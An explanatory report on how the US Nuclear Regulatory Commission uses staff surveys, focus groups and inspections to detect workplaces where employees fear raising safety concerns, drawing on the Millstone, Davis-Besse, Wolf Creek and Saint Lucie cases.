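# How Nuclear Regulators Use Staff Surveys to Find Workplaces Where People Fear Raising Safety Concerns

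## What a safety-conscious work environment is and what the NRC can do when staff are afraid to speak

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear reactors, fuel plants and other users of radioactive material. It expects every licensee (a company or institution that holds one of its licences) to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, where employees feel free to raise safety concerns with management and the NRC without fear of retaliation. Inspectors cannot measure this directly because it depends largely on what employees believe will happen to them if they speak up. Staff surveys, backed up by interviews, are one of the main tools for learning what employees believe.

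The NRC depends on plant staff because its inspectors see so little of the work. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 95 operating commercial reactors under NRC oversight, with thousands of inspection hours for each. By comparison, the staff at a site with 800 full-time workers work about 1.6 million hours a year. An operator or a welder will usually find a fault long before an inspector does. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) makes the same point, and names Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio as plants that had severe safety problems because managers ignored workers or retaliated against them.

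*Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) is the NRC's founding policy statement on safety-conscious work environments. It grew out of a 1993 review of how well the agency protected people from retaliation. The NRC reasons that the licensee has primary responsibility for safety, knows the plant in detail and has the resources to fix problems, so employees should normally raise a concern with their employer before they go to the NRC, or at the same time. They may still go to the NRC whenever they like, but the agency wants to be a "safety valve" rather than the usual place for complaints. Some commenters on the 1995 draft feared that this would discourage employees from approaching the NRC at all. The agency removed a passage about employees' duty to inform their employer, but still expected that they normally would.

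The NRC uses the term "chilling effect" when someone comes to believe that an employer discourages or suppresses safety concerns. The NRC's 2012 blog post *The Importance of Paying Attention to "Chill"* calls this perception an "effect" if one person holds it and a "work environment" if a group does. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 describes a chilled work environment as one where the effect has spread to several individuals, a shift crew, a functional group or a whole level of the workforce. According to the blog post, a slow response to a concern, or no response, can create the same perception as outright discrimination.

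A safety-conscious work environment is one trait of nuclear safety culture, the values and behaviours by which leaders and staff put safety above competing goals. People in the industry often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes problems when a plant has, for example, sloppy procedures but staff who are willing to complain about them.

### What the NRC can enforce and what it can only expect

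Retaliation is against the law. The rule for reactors is section 50.7 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.7, and parallel sections cover other licensees. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), which the industry knows as RIS 2005-18, breaks retaliation into four elements:

- The employee did something the law protects, such as reporting a possible violation, refusing to take part in an unlawful practice or testifying before Congress.
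- The employer took an adverse action, for instance a dismissal or a demotion.
- The employer knew about the protected activity.
- The employer acted at least in part because of it.

The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* says the agency values employees' freedom to speak "regardless of the merits of the concern". The NRC can take action against the licensee, the contractor and, where warranted, the individual manager, but it cannot get anyone's job back. For a personal remedy, the employee has to go to the Department of Labor, which has its own powers under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act.

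Proving such a case is hard. Of the reactor discrimination concerns brought to the NRC in 2024, only 41 percent included facts that would support an inference of retaliation. By the end of April 2025, the agency had substantiated none of that year's discrimination concerns, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Even when the NRC issues a penalty, it may later withdraw it. Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021), a law firm's account, describes how NRC staff withdrew a notice of violation and a fine against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, after a hearing board ruled that filing an internal complaint about a hostile work environment is not an adverse employment action against the person complained of.

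The NRC bans retaliation, but in RIS 2005-18 it described a safety-conscious work environment as "expected, although not required by regulation". Its 1996 statement said that the agency's expectations create no new requirements, and in 2003 the NRC declined to turn the expectation into a rule. Employee concerns programs, which let staff raise concerns outside the line of management, are also optional. The wording of the retaliation ban may have changed recently. Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* gives November 2026 as the deadline for final rules in a wholesale rewriting of NRC regulations.

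Staff can fear retaliation even where the NRC finds no violation to punish, as happened at the University of Missouri's research reactor. In May 2000 NRC investigators began looking into a claim that managers there had discriminated against a senior research scientist for raising safety concerns. They could not substantiate the claim and identified no violation of NRC requirements. But they did substantiate an anonymous allegation that management had created a chilling effect, and concluded that staff were reluctant to raise concerns for fear of retaliation, as the NRC (2001) told the university's chancellor. The agency had cited the reactor in 1994 for discriminating against two employees, and the university had then taken steps to reassure the rest. Sanctions for retaliation would have done nothing about the fear investigators found six years later, which counts against the argument by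 some commenters on the 1995 draft that the NRC needed no policy on work environments if it used its existing sanctions.

### How the NRC notices

Allegations are the warnings that take the NRC the least effort to get. An allegation is a safety or regulatory concern about a licensee that someone brings to the agency and whose validity nobody has yet established. The NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, materials licensees and their suppliers in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. One allegation can contain several concerns. The NRC reports that chilling effect concerns were the largest category for reactors in 2023, at 13 percent of the total. Their number fell by 40 percent in 2024.

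For each reactor site, NRC staff count the allegations from onsite sources: current and former employees, contractors, and anonymous callers, whom they assume to be insiders. They compare the count with the median for all operating sites, allowing for size. A two-unit site gets a closer look if its count is more than three times the median. In 2024 the median was three, so the threshold for a two-unit site was nine. Two sites exceeded it, Quad Cities in Illinois with 11 allegations and Saint Lucie in Florida with 20.

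The NRC also publishes newer counts, updated monthly, which are slightly higher because they include allegations from all sources outside the agency. In its *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, allegations about Saint Lucie fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025, with 2 in the first half of 2026. Allegations about Palisades, in Michigan, rose from 3 to 8 over the same two years, with 6 in the first half of 2026.

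These numbers are ambiguous. A high count may mean that staff have lost confidence in their managers, or that a big maintenance project has brought many contractors to the site. A low count could come from a contented workforce or a frightened one. Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors. In RIS 2005-18, the NRC suggested that licensees compare the number of allegations with the number of concerns that staff raise internally, and track the share submitted anonymously, but warned that no single indicator is sufficient. Sometimes the content of the allegations matters more than the count. At San Onofre in California, anonymous calls and e-mails from plant insiders prompted the NRC's inquiry and its letter of March 2010, according to a lawsuit described in Insurance Journal's *Whistleblower Sues California Nuclear Plant, Claims Firing Retaliatory* (2011).

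The other signals come from inspectors. Every two years, a team examines how each plant finds and fixes its problems. The NRC's procedure for that inspection (NRC, 2023) includes confirming that the licensee has a safety-conscious work environment. The team talks to staff and reads entries in the corrective action program, the system in which a plant records problems and tracks their repair.

Inspectors' findings can depend on which departments they interview, as they did at Saint Lucie in 2024. In the routine inspection that ended in June, inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They concluded that individuals felt free to raise concerns, although most were hesitant to use the employee concerns program. A specialist in safety culture then led a separate review of the operations department, which runs the reactors. After about 75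 interviews, the NRC found that senior managers' behaviour had chilled the department so much that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command.

### The follow-up inspection

When signs accumulate that staff are afraid to raise safety concerns, the head of an NRC regional office can send a team under Inspection Procedure 93100, whose current version is *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021). An Allegation Review Board, the panel of NRC staff that decides how to handle each allegation, may recommend the inspection. It may also be prompted by a previous finding that a plant has a chilled work environment, or by an earlier inspection that found a safety culture problem the licensee had missed.

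The team first reads the past 18 months of allegations, employee concerns and related corrective action records. It looks for reports of managers discouraging people from raising concerns, and for heavy overtime, cost and schedule pressure, large backlogs and repeatedly delayed repairs, which tend to keep people silent. The team then holds focus groups and interviews. For a focus group, inspectors use the site's organisation charts to pick 8 to 12 people at random from one work group, so that managers do not choose who attends. One inspector leads the discussion for about an hour while another takes notes. Supervisors meet separately. The NRC considers it sufficient to talk to 10 to 20 percent of a work group, or fewer if further conversations add nothing new. Individual interviews last about half an hour and include the people who raised the original concern, their managers and the head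 of the employee concerns program.

Inspectors tell participants that the results will be published in a report without identifying anyone. Anyone who wants the NRC to respond to a specific concern has to contact the inspectors privately, and the NRC then treats the concern as an allegation. By the end, the team should know which concerns people hesitate to raise, which channels they hesitate to use, which groups are affected, how long this has gone on and whose behaviour caused it. A licensee told only that its plant has a chilled work environment would have little idea where to start fixing it.

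### What a survey covers and what interviews add

In RIS 2005-18 the NRC offered licensees five topics for a survey of the work environment, without fixing the wording of the items:

- whether staff know the company's policies and the channels open to them
- whether managers' behaviour encourages people to raise concerns
- whether workers are willing to raise them
- whether the normal and alternative channels work
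- whether management can detect and prevent retaliation

The guidance favours using surveyors who are independent of the groups they survey, including space for written comments, and giving staff time to answer during working hours. Before the survey, the employer should explain how it will protect identities and use the answers. Afterwards, it should tell the workforce the results and draw up action plans for particular work groups as well as the whole site.

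Procedure 93100 lists questions for inspectors to ask in person. For example, they ask whether the interviewee knows of a colleague who got negative feedback for filing a condition report, the form that enters a problem into the corrective action program. They also ask whether anything in the last 18 months could have discouraged a staff member from identifying a safety concern, and who has worked a lot of overtime and why. In each case the NRC wants the interviewee to describe what happened. Several of the questions are about other people's experience, which probably makes them easier to answer honestly than "are you afraid?"

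Questionnaires and focus groups make up for each other's weaknesses. A questionnaire can reach everyone, and it yields figures that an assessor can compare between departments and years, but it does not show why a department scored low. An assessor can learn the reason from a focus group, but workers must speak in front of colleagues and two federal officials, and anyone who fears retaliation may well keep quiet.

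### The letter, the plan and the closing inspection

When the NRC concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs correction, it typically issues a chilling effect letter, a public letter in which it states that finding and asks the employer to assess and correct the problem. In 2014, the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* gave a separate title to letters that respond to a finding of discrimination, which had also been called chilling effect letters and may go out before anyone has established that other staff are afraid. The NRC has discretion over whether to issue a chilling effect letter, and it issued none in 2024, despite its finding about the operators at Saint Lucie. It followed up there with further inspections in December 2024 and March 2025, and reviewed two independent assessments of the plant's safety culture. The March team found no new problems.

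Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant* reports that allegations at Wolf Creek, a single-reactor plant in Kansas, had been rising since 2010, and that 19 concerns were about the work environment. In May 2013 the Department of Labor's safety agency found reasonable cause to believe that Enercon, a contractor, had illegally fired a worker for raising concerns. Wolf Creek's own employee concerns staff had investigated the firing and attributed it to performance. In June NRC inspectors judged the plant's safety culture adequate and improving, but noted difficulties in a few work groups. On 19 August the NRC sent a chilling effect letter, citing the Enercon finding and a chilled environment in the quality assurance group, which audits safety-related work.

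The NRC wanted some answers within 30 days and the rest within six months. Wolf Creek's chief executive replied in September. *Response to NRC Letter Regarding Work Environment Issues at Wolf Creek* (Sunseri, 2013) reported weak oversight of the work environment, weaknesses in the employee concerns program, and leaders who lacked the skills to recognise such problems. The company had already brought in an outside consultant to study the quality group for a week. It planned easier ways to file condition reports, a review of proposed personnel actions for signs of retaliation, and a confidential survey of all site staff later that month, with a second survey to measure progress. The first survey was meant to provide a baseline, but by then the company had spent some weeks telling staff that their concerns were welcome. That may have raised the baseline scores a little and made later progress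 look smaller.

Company officials reported on their progress at a public meeting with the NRC on 22 January 2014. The later surveys gave positive results, but before closing the case the NRC sent inspectors back in January and February 2015 to review the corrective actions and interview employees. In April, almost twenty months after the letter, the NRC (2015) announced that the company had adequately addressed the concerns.

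The timetable varies by case. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the NRC (2016) gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan and scheduled a public meeting for about two weeks after that. The University of Missouri had 60 days.

| Year | Site | Instrument | What the employer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Millstone, Connecticut | Order | Bring in an independent third party to oversee how it handled employees' concerns |
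| 2001 | University of Missouri research reactor | Letter | Assess whether staff could report problems without fear; independent review optional, no survey specified |
| 2010 | San Onofre, California | Letter | Address a climate in which workers feared retribution |
| 2013 | Wolf Creek, Kansas | Letter | Report on staff's willingness to raise concerns; the company planned two surveys |
| 2016 | Watts Bar, Tennessee | Letter | Submit a plan to correct the chilled environment among operations staff |

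In the Missouri case, the NRC's letter used its statutory powers to require a written answer under oath about the current state of the workplace and whether the earlier corrective actions still worked. The NRC could therefore compel the university to assess its workplace and report truthfully, but the university chose the method, and the NRC could only request that it present the results in public. Wolf Creek's reply set out pages of planned surveys, training and reviews, but Sunseri closed the covering letter with the sentence "This letter contains no regulatory commitments." If the company had then dropped the second survey, the NRC would have had reason to object and carry out more inspections, but no formal promise to enforce.

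A confirmatory order provides that promise. It is legally binding and records commitments that the licensee has agreed to, often after mediation, so a licensee that skips a survey it agreed to has violated the order and the NRC can penalise it. The drawback is that the licensee helps write the terms. The process also usually depends on the retaliation ban or some other enforceable rule, since the NRC offers this kind of mediation once an investigation and an enforcement panel have concluded that enforcement is warranted. Investigators at the Missouri reactor had found fear but no violation, so there was nothing to mediate. The NRC can also issue an order without the licensee's agreement, as it did at Millstone in 1996.

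## Millstone, 1996 to 1999: the first plant kept shut until its staff would speak up

Millstone is on the coast at Waterford, Connecticut. In the 1990s it had three reactors, run by Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities. From the late 1980s its workers brought many safety concerns and complaints of retaliation to the NRC, with an average of 42 allegations a year over the decade that an NRC team later reviewed. One NRC case record, with the names blacked out, describes an employee who told a manager in writing that he was not satisfied with the company's answers about spent fuel and might take "definitive action, possibly with the NRC". He later wrote that a task force was not addressing his concerns, and took them to the company's nuclear safety concerns program and the NRC.

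The company had known for years that something was wrong. In August 1991 an internal task group blamed a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers, and later studies agreed. According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), common findings were that managers did not resolve the problems they identified and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns rather than reward them. The NRC had substantiated many of the complaints and penalised the company, but the company continued to handle concerns badly.

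The reactors shut down for technical reasons, though, not because of fear among the staff. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), written by the head of the NRC's staff, gives the reasons for all three shutdowns. Unit 1 shut down for refuelling in November 1995, and the NRC then identified possible violations in how the plant handled and cooled spent fuel. The company shut Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris could have clogged valves in an emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 on 30 March because some isolation valves did not meet NRC requirements. In June the NRC put all three in a watch-list category for plants that could not restart without authorisation from the Commission, the five-member panel that heads the agency.

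### The order of October 1996

The NRC issued its order on employee concerns on 24 October 1996. Part of its reasoning was that some employees had apparently been reluctant to report defects, since so many were now coming to light at all three units. This inference is weak by itself, because perhaps nobody had looked for the defects, but the NRC team's case studies of individual employees supported it.

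The NRC's policy statement of five months earlier had bound nobody, but the order set binding conditions for one site. Before any Millstone reactor could restart, the company had to:

- submit, within 60 days, a plan for resolving employees' safety issues and protecting those who raised them, and begin to carry it out
- propose, within 30 days, an independent third party to oversee the plan, subject to NRC approval
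- give the third party's staff unfettered access to the site and answer each of their recommendations

The third party's team had to be made up of people who had not been directly involved in the Millstone activities it would oversee. It had to be able to survey employees and audit harassment investigations. At least quarterly, it had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so that the company did not see the findings before the NRC did. If a worker brought the team a safety concern, the team was to suggest taking it to the company, then to the NRC. If the worker refused both, the team itself had to pass the concern to the NRC.

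Read strictly, the order required a plan and an overseer before restart, but not proof that staff had stopped fearing to raise concerns. That proof became part of the restart decision later, through criteria the company wrote. The oversight had no end date and would continue until the company's performance convinced the NRC that it had corrected the original conditions.

### Why the NRC did not run the survey itself

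The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 1996 reviewing how well the government protected nuclear employees. GAO reported in *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997) that the NRC did not know how many workers hesitated to raise concerns. An NRC review team had recommended in January 1994 that the agency develop a survey, and the research organisation Battelle had outlined one that the NRC could mail to workers at a sample of plants. NRC staff advised against the survey in November 1994, citing its cost and expecting other reforms to provide the same information. The agency relied on its inspectors' interviews instead, but the team that studied Millstone concluded that inspectors generally understated the chilling effect. GAO recommended a survey or some other systematic way of asking employees. The NRC did not address this recommendation in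 its comments on GAO's draft report.

GAO also found that workers who suffered retaliation waited a long time for a remedy. The law gave the Department of Labor 30 days for its initial investigation, but the department met that limit in only 16 percent of 164 cases and took 128 days on average. An appeal to a judge took another nine months on average, and a final decision from the Secretary of Labor's office still took 16 months in fiscal year 1996. Some cases had run for over five years, during which the employee might be out of work and paying a lawyer.

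Some industry managers and lawyers interviewed for GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997) complained instead that two agencies investigated the same allegation, and that employees filed frivolous claims to protect themselves from layoffs or poor evaluations. NRC investigators had found no discrimination in 96 of the 106 cases they closed in fiscal year 1996, but retaliation is hard to prove, so that figure is not evidence of abuse. Neither the managers nor their trade association had data on how common abuse was, and officials at both agencies rejected the charge.

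### Choosing Little Harbor Consultants

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants in letters beginning in December 1996. NRC staff read the team members' résumés, interviewed each of them by telephone, and asked both firms to certify under oath that Little Harbor was financially independent of the company. The team's leader had chaired a review group at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, another member had coordinated an employee concerns program, and a third was a lawyer who specialised in wrongful discharge. The NRC approved the firm conditionally in April 1997 and formally in August.

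The company was paying Little Harbor, the consultants overseeing it, so they might have been tempted to write flattering reports in the hope of more work. To remove that incentive, the contract barred Little Harbor from working at any Northeast Utilities facility for 12 months after the order ended (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*).

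Little Harbor presented its findings at public meetings near the site. By April 1998 it had made about 111 recommendations. It fully accepted the company's response to 43, accepted 24 more but wanted to monitor the repairs, and was still evaluating 40. The company had not yet responded to the other four. The NRC also checked the consultants' work. It found their first quarterly report not detailed enough, because it mostly referred readers to slides from the meetings, but was satisfied with the next one.

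### How the consultants and the company measured fear

Little Harbor relied mainly on structured interviews. Its consultants questioned 239 people in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing them from every work group and department. They asked whether people were willing to raise concerns, whether they trusted the company to handle those concerns properly, and what the general work environment was like. The first round served as the baseline for the second.

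The consultants combined the answers with what they learned from investigating incidents and reviewing programs, and rated the site on 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. The scale ran from red, a significant weakness, through three grades of yellow to green, which meant world class. Red or the lowest yellow was not acceptable for restart. They then grouped the attributes under the company's four restart criteria:

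- employees are willing to raise concerns
- managers evaluate, prioritise and resolve employees' issues effectively
- the employee concerns program deals effectively with issues that other channels have not resolved
- line managers find and fix the areas where the work environment is in trouble

The company wrote its own criteria and was free to set them low, but they were at least broad enough that it could fail them. Little Harbor had pressed for them, complaining in May 1997 that the company's first plan contained no clear criteria for success.

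The company ran surveys of its own. In one, staff rated their supervisors and managers from 1 (ineffective) to 8 (extraordinary), and anyone who scored below 4 had to work on an improvement plan. The November 1997 round drew 2,597 responses, a third of them from contractors. A panel of employee volunteers also surveyed about 300 people each quarter, returned to a core of 40 to 50 as a benchmark, and ran quick surveys after disciplinary cases that might frighten people. Callan reports these figures:

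| Measure | 1996 | 1997 | Early 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' average score in the staff survey | 4.71 | 5.70 in June, 5.80 in November | – |
| Concerns brought to the company | 96 | 199 | 47 in January and February |
| Allegations brought to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 in January and February |
| Open problem areas | – | 33 at mid-year | 9 in March |

Millstone's 74 allegations in 1997 were the most for any US nuclear plant that year. Callan did not take this as a sign of failure, since managers were urging staff to speak up and the company was receiving far more concerns than the NRC was. The rise in internal concerns per allegation, from about 1.4 in 1996 to nearly 5 in early 1998, supports his view.

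Survey averages could still hide serious mistakes. In the summer of 1997, while the leadership scores were rising, managers took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. The company later judged the action inappropriate and reversed it. It then set up an executive board to review every proposed reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal for signs of retaliation. The board handled more than 730 cases in 1998.

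### Tracking the departments where people would not speak

The company kept a list of "focus areas", which it later called "problem areas". John Carlin, the vice president in charge of the work environment, defined them as groups or events where those involved were unable or unwilling to raise or resolve important issues. His staff found them through surveys, employee concern cases, Little Harbor's interviews and managers' observations, and wrote an action plan for each.

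NRC staff had doubts about the fall from 33 areas to nine, the clearest apparent sign of progress in the table. They noticed that the company had added no new areas to the list even though its specialists were busy intervening in troubled groups. The company explained that it no longer listed a group if it had caught the trouble early and begun to act. The NRC accepted the policy but warned that the count might no longer be a useful indicator.

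By January 1999 the company had identified 54 areas and considered 47 resolved, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999). When a commissioner asked what closing an area meant, Carlin replied that the action plan had to be finished, and that his staff also interviewed the group and its supervisors, checked the survey data and kept monitoring afterwards. In two of the seven areas still open, the problem was individual leaders, whom a coming reorganisation would probably move. He was also looking at nine more areas flagged in the latest survey.

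### The restart and the end of the order

On 7 April 1998 Little Harbor rated the company acceptable for restart on all four criteria, but noted that the company was devoting extraordinary resources to the work environment, including an employee concerns staff that had grown from three or four people to about 25. The company had already told the NRC that it was ready, and Callan's staff agreed. On 15 June the Commission authorised the restart of Unit 3 on condition that Little Harbor stayed. The reactor started up in July, 27 months after shutting down.

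In January 1999, Travers, Callan's successor, recommended closing the order. NRC staff had visited about every three weeks since May and carried out two evaluations, each lasting a week. Travers cited a substantial drop in allegations over four to five months, good survey results, and Little Harbor's statement that it would support ending its role. He also conceded "some fragility" in the programs.

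At the NRC hearing that month, the company reported that 96 percent of respondents to its December survey thought their immediate supervisor was interested in hearing their safety concerns, and about 85 percent thought the site had a healthy work environment. Bruce Kenyon, who ran the utility's power plants, argued that continuous monitoring by Little Harbor was no longer necessary. Mike Morris, the utility's chairman, added that employees at a recent breakfast had felt comfortable raising any issue with him. His account is weak evidence, because workers who fear management are unlikely to show it in front of the chairman.

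Shirley Jackson, who chaired the Commission, asked why more people were requesting confidentiality if they trusted their leaders. Carlin attributed the increase to the reorganisation, which would cut the number of managers from about 126 to 58 and had left some people disappointed and wanting privacy. A colleague pointed out that staff were moving from anonymous reports to confidential ones, which suggested more trust. Jackson told them to keep watching the trend. She also acknowledged that some critics accused the NRC of trying to "whitewash" harassment at Millstone. She replied that she had ordered NRC staff to respond within days to a new report by the agency's inspector general on how they had handled harassment complaints there.

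The Commission approved lifting the order on 9 March 1999. Unit 2 had not yet restarted when the commissioners voted. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows four commissioners in favour and Jackson partly against. She accepted that the work environment had improved, but objected that the NRC staff's case rested partly on audits the company had only promised. She wanted the audits to be binding until the reorganisation was complete and the Commission had decided on Unit 2. The majority trusted the company to keep its word and asked for continued NRC inspections.

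The company planned to give those audits to Little Harbor, which meant dropping the 12-month ban from the contract. NRC staff did not object because they thought the consultants had been suitably critical and local people trusted them. But if a regulator waives such a ban once, the next consultant may expect the same waiver and write with future work in mind.

Twenty years later, the plant had a new owner, Dominion Energy, and was drawing few complaints. The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) reports three allegations for 2020, no more than the industry average.

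### What the shutdown gave the NRC

Some of the people GAO interviewed said that only shutting down a plant really affected licensees. The maximum fine for retaliation was then $110,000 a day. Millstone's reactors were already shut down, so the NRC did not have to threaten anything. The company had no electricity from them to sell and could not restart them without the Commission's vote. The company accepted outside interviewers, public grading and a board to review discipline. Wolf Creek, which was running when it received its letter, made no binding commitments.

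Millstone's employees knew that their jobs depended on a restart and that reporting fear would delay it. This pressure may also have distorted the measurements, which is a reason to give more weight to Little Harbor's interviews and case reviews than to the company's percentages.

The NRC's leverage also depended on Millstone already being shut down because of faulty valves and poor engineering records. To gain the same leverage over a running plant, the NRC would first have to order a shutdown and defend that order, even though no rule requires a safety-conscious work environment.

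## Davis-Besse, and how falling plant performance came to trigger a safety culture assessment

On 16 February 2002, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company shut down Davis-Besse, its single-reactor plant at Oak Harbor, Ohio, to refuel. The NRC had asked plants to inspect the nozzles that carry control rods through the steel head of the reactor vessel. The company found that the steel near nozzle 3 had corroded away, leaving a hole 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only the stainless steel liner at the bottom of the hole still held back the reactor's cooling water. The company concluded that this water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracks in the nozzle and corroded the head.

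An NRC team that arrived in March found evidence of the corrosion dating from at least 1998, and concluded that the company had missed several chances to notice it. The company therefore had to explain why it had failed to act, as well as how the corrosion had happened. NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) lists seven studies the company produced on management and human performance, on subjects including engineering, quality assurance and the weak position of the operations department. Richard Wilkins, a company spokesman, told EHS Today that there had been a "lack of robust questioning" and that the safety culture "was not where it needed to be".

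### Whether the staff had been afraid

At Millstone, employees had raised concerns and suffered for it. It is less clear that fear played much part at Davis-Besse. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts it among the plants with a chilled work environment, but the company disagreed. Myers (2004), the company's chief operating officer, wrote in *Supplement to the Integrated Report to Support Restart* that none of the studies had found the work environment to be a root cause, though one listed it as a contributing cause. He also noted that the NRC had received only five allegations about the plant from 1999 to 2001, that only one other site in the country had fewer, and that staff had filed over 3,000 condition reports in 2001 alone.

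A ranking of plants by their allegations in 2001 would have placed Davis-Besse among the healthiest in the country, even though its reactor head was corroding. In 2003, most employees told outside assessors that raising issues had never been a problem, but getting them resolved had been. The assessors warned that staff might become apathetic about reporting again. The employees were recalling events a year after the corrosion was discovered, and under new managers, so their answers cannot rule out that some people had been afraid. But they suggest that a survey about retaliation alone would have missed much of what was wrong.

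### The outside assessment of February 2003

The company ran its first survey of the work environment in August 2002. In response it wrote a policy, trained its managers, replaced an ombudsman with an employee concerns program and set up a panel to check proposed disciplinary actions for signs of retaliation. It had also promised the NRC an independent evaluation of the whole safety culture. Consultants from Performance, Safety, and Health Associates carried this out the following February and published it as *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003).

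The consultants invited all 830 permanent, full-time staff to fill in a paper questionnaire, and 661 (79.6 percent) did. They requested 96 interviews and got 88. Six of the eight people they missed worked in operations. They also observed more than 50 meetings, shift handovers and other activities, and asked interviewees to rate the plant on standard scales. They trusted a finding more if several of these methods produced it.

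Five groups tended to score lowest on commitment to the organisation, job satisfaction, communication and cohesion: radiation protection and chemistry (treated as one group), maintenance, design engineering, plant engineering, and security. Maintenance and security staff were also the most sceptical that they could report problems without blame. The whole site scored high on attention to safety, but managers had a more positive view than everyone else. The consultants said they did not typically see this gap at other nuclear plants where they had used the same questionnaire.

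In meetings that mixed several levels of staff, the observers saw that senior people did most of the talking and junior staff rarely offered alternatives or challenged an assumption. People exchanged more information when senior managers were absent. A questionnaire could easily have missed this pattern. Many staff had been working 12-hour days six days a week, or 10-hour days seven days a week, for six months or more. The consultants concluded that the plant did not yet have all the characteristics of a good safety culture. Many of the people they interviewed, including top managers, could not tell a safety culture from a safety-conscious work environment.

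The NRC (2004) then checked the consultants' work. Its inspectors reviewed the questions, the statistics and the assessors' qualifications, and compared a sample of the data with the conclusions. They also interviewed 39 randomly chosen staff and 20 supervisors and managers, and got similar answers. Their main criticism was that the company, rather than the consultants, had selected the interviewees. They did not think this had distorted the results, since the different methods agreed. That agreement supports the broad pattern, but interviewees picked by the company may still be careful about what they say.

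The inspectors also objected to how the company rated its readiness to restart. Managers from 21 departments gave colour ratings to dozens of attributes of safety culture, and the company averaged the ratings. The inspectors warned that averaging could hide serious problems among minor ones and lead to a wrong recommendation. The company replaced the averages with a written judgement on each area.

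### The survey that held up the restart

In November 2003, the company repeated a March survey with a few questions clarified. Site-wide results improved. According to Myers, nearly 90 percent of staff felt free to raise safety or quality concerns without fear of retaliation, and more than 90 percent knew of no retaliation in the previous six months. But operations, plant engineering, quality assurance and, to a lesser extent, maintenance gave more negative answers than in March to questions about the work environment, the priority of production over safety, and whether condition reports achieved anything. These departments run the reactor, look after its equipment and audit the work. The NRC refused to close the relevant item on its restart checklist until it understood the decline.

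The company brought in five outside experts, who held small group interviews in late December with more than half the people in each department of concern except maintenance. The experts attributed the decline to poor communication, long hours, a work schedule that staff did not believe, remarks by senior managers, and a feeling that people were filing too many trivial condition reports. Myers argued that the main reasons did not reflect badly on the work environment. He left the managers' remarks off his list, which employees had described as inconsistent with the company's expectations for that environment.

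Myers also cited a fall in the number of concerns reaching the employee concerns program, from more than 20 a month to fewer than ten, as a sign of growing confidence. At Millstone, however, the NRC had been reassured by a rise in internal concerns, so a fall could also be a sign of declining confidence. More worrying, NRC inspectors had found that the program had received more than ten complaints that managers were discouraging workers from writing condition reports. The program's staff investigated each complaint on its own, substantiated none and never asked whether there was a trend.

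### Five years of outside assessments

The NRC sent another team to look into the November results. The team concluded that the company had identified the causes of the decline and had acted on some of them. On 8 March 2004 the NRC approved the restart and issued a confirmatory order requiring the company to hire outside organisations every year for five years to assess operations, engineering, the corrective action program and safety culture, including the work environment. The company had to name the assessors and describe their qualifications and plans 90 days in advance, and to send the NRC the results within 45 days of each assessment.

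An NRC inspection that summer showed why the agency wanted to keep monitoring the plant. From 11 focus groups and some individual interviews, the NRC (2004) concluded that the work environment was acceptable for continued operation and that the company's repairs had generally helped. But some operations and maintenance staff had become less willing to report their own errors or challenge senior managers. The inspectors blamed poor communication about two events and noted that managers had no way to check whether staff had understood their messages.

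The company surveyed its staff again in October 2004. It used an independent team to lead sessions in which employees from all levels discussed the reasons for the results, according to the action plan it sent the NRC. It also let a cross-section of employees hear the outside assessors present the findings of the first yearly assessment, so that they did not have to rely on managers' summaries.

The NRC reviewed 20 assessments under the order, one for each of the four subjects in each of five years. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in September 2009 the NRC concluded that the company had met the order's conditions. Inspectors had paid particular attention to the work environment, looking for new signs of weakness, but the NRC's conclusion was about compliance and didn't measure how far staff confidence had recovered. The corrosion also cost the company $28 million in a settlement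 with the Department of Justice, on top of an NRC fine proposed at $5.45 million, according to ISHN.

### The Commission refuses a rule and builds a trigger

On 26 March 2003, while Davis-Besse was still shut down, the Commission rejected its staff's recommendation to write a rule for overseeing work environments. The recommendation came from a review, begun in April 2000, of how the agency handled discrimination cases. According to NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, the Commission instead told the staff to work with interested parties to develop guidance on best practices, which became RIS 2005-18 in 2005. The Union of Concerned Scientists had petitioned in 1999 for a narrower rule requiring companies to train their supervisors on the ban on retaliation.

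The NRC had no safety culture rule to enforce, so it needed another reason to examine a plant's culture. In 2006 it added safety culture to the Reactor Oversight Process, its programme for inspecting and rating operating reactors. The NRC largely leaves operators to manage the culture at plants that perform well, and looks more closely as performance declines.

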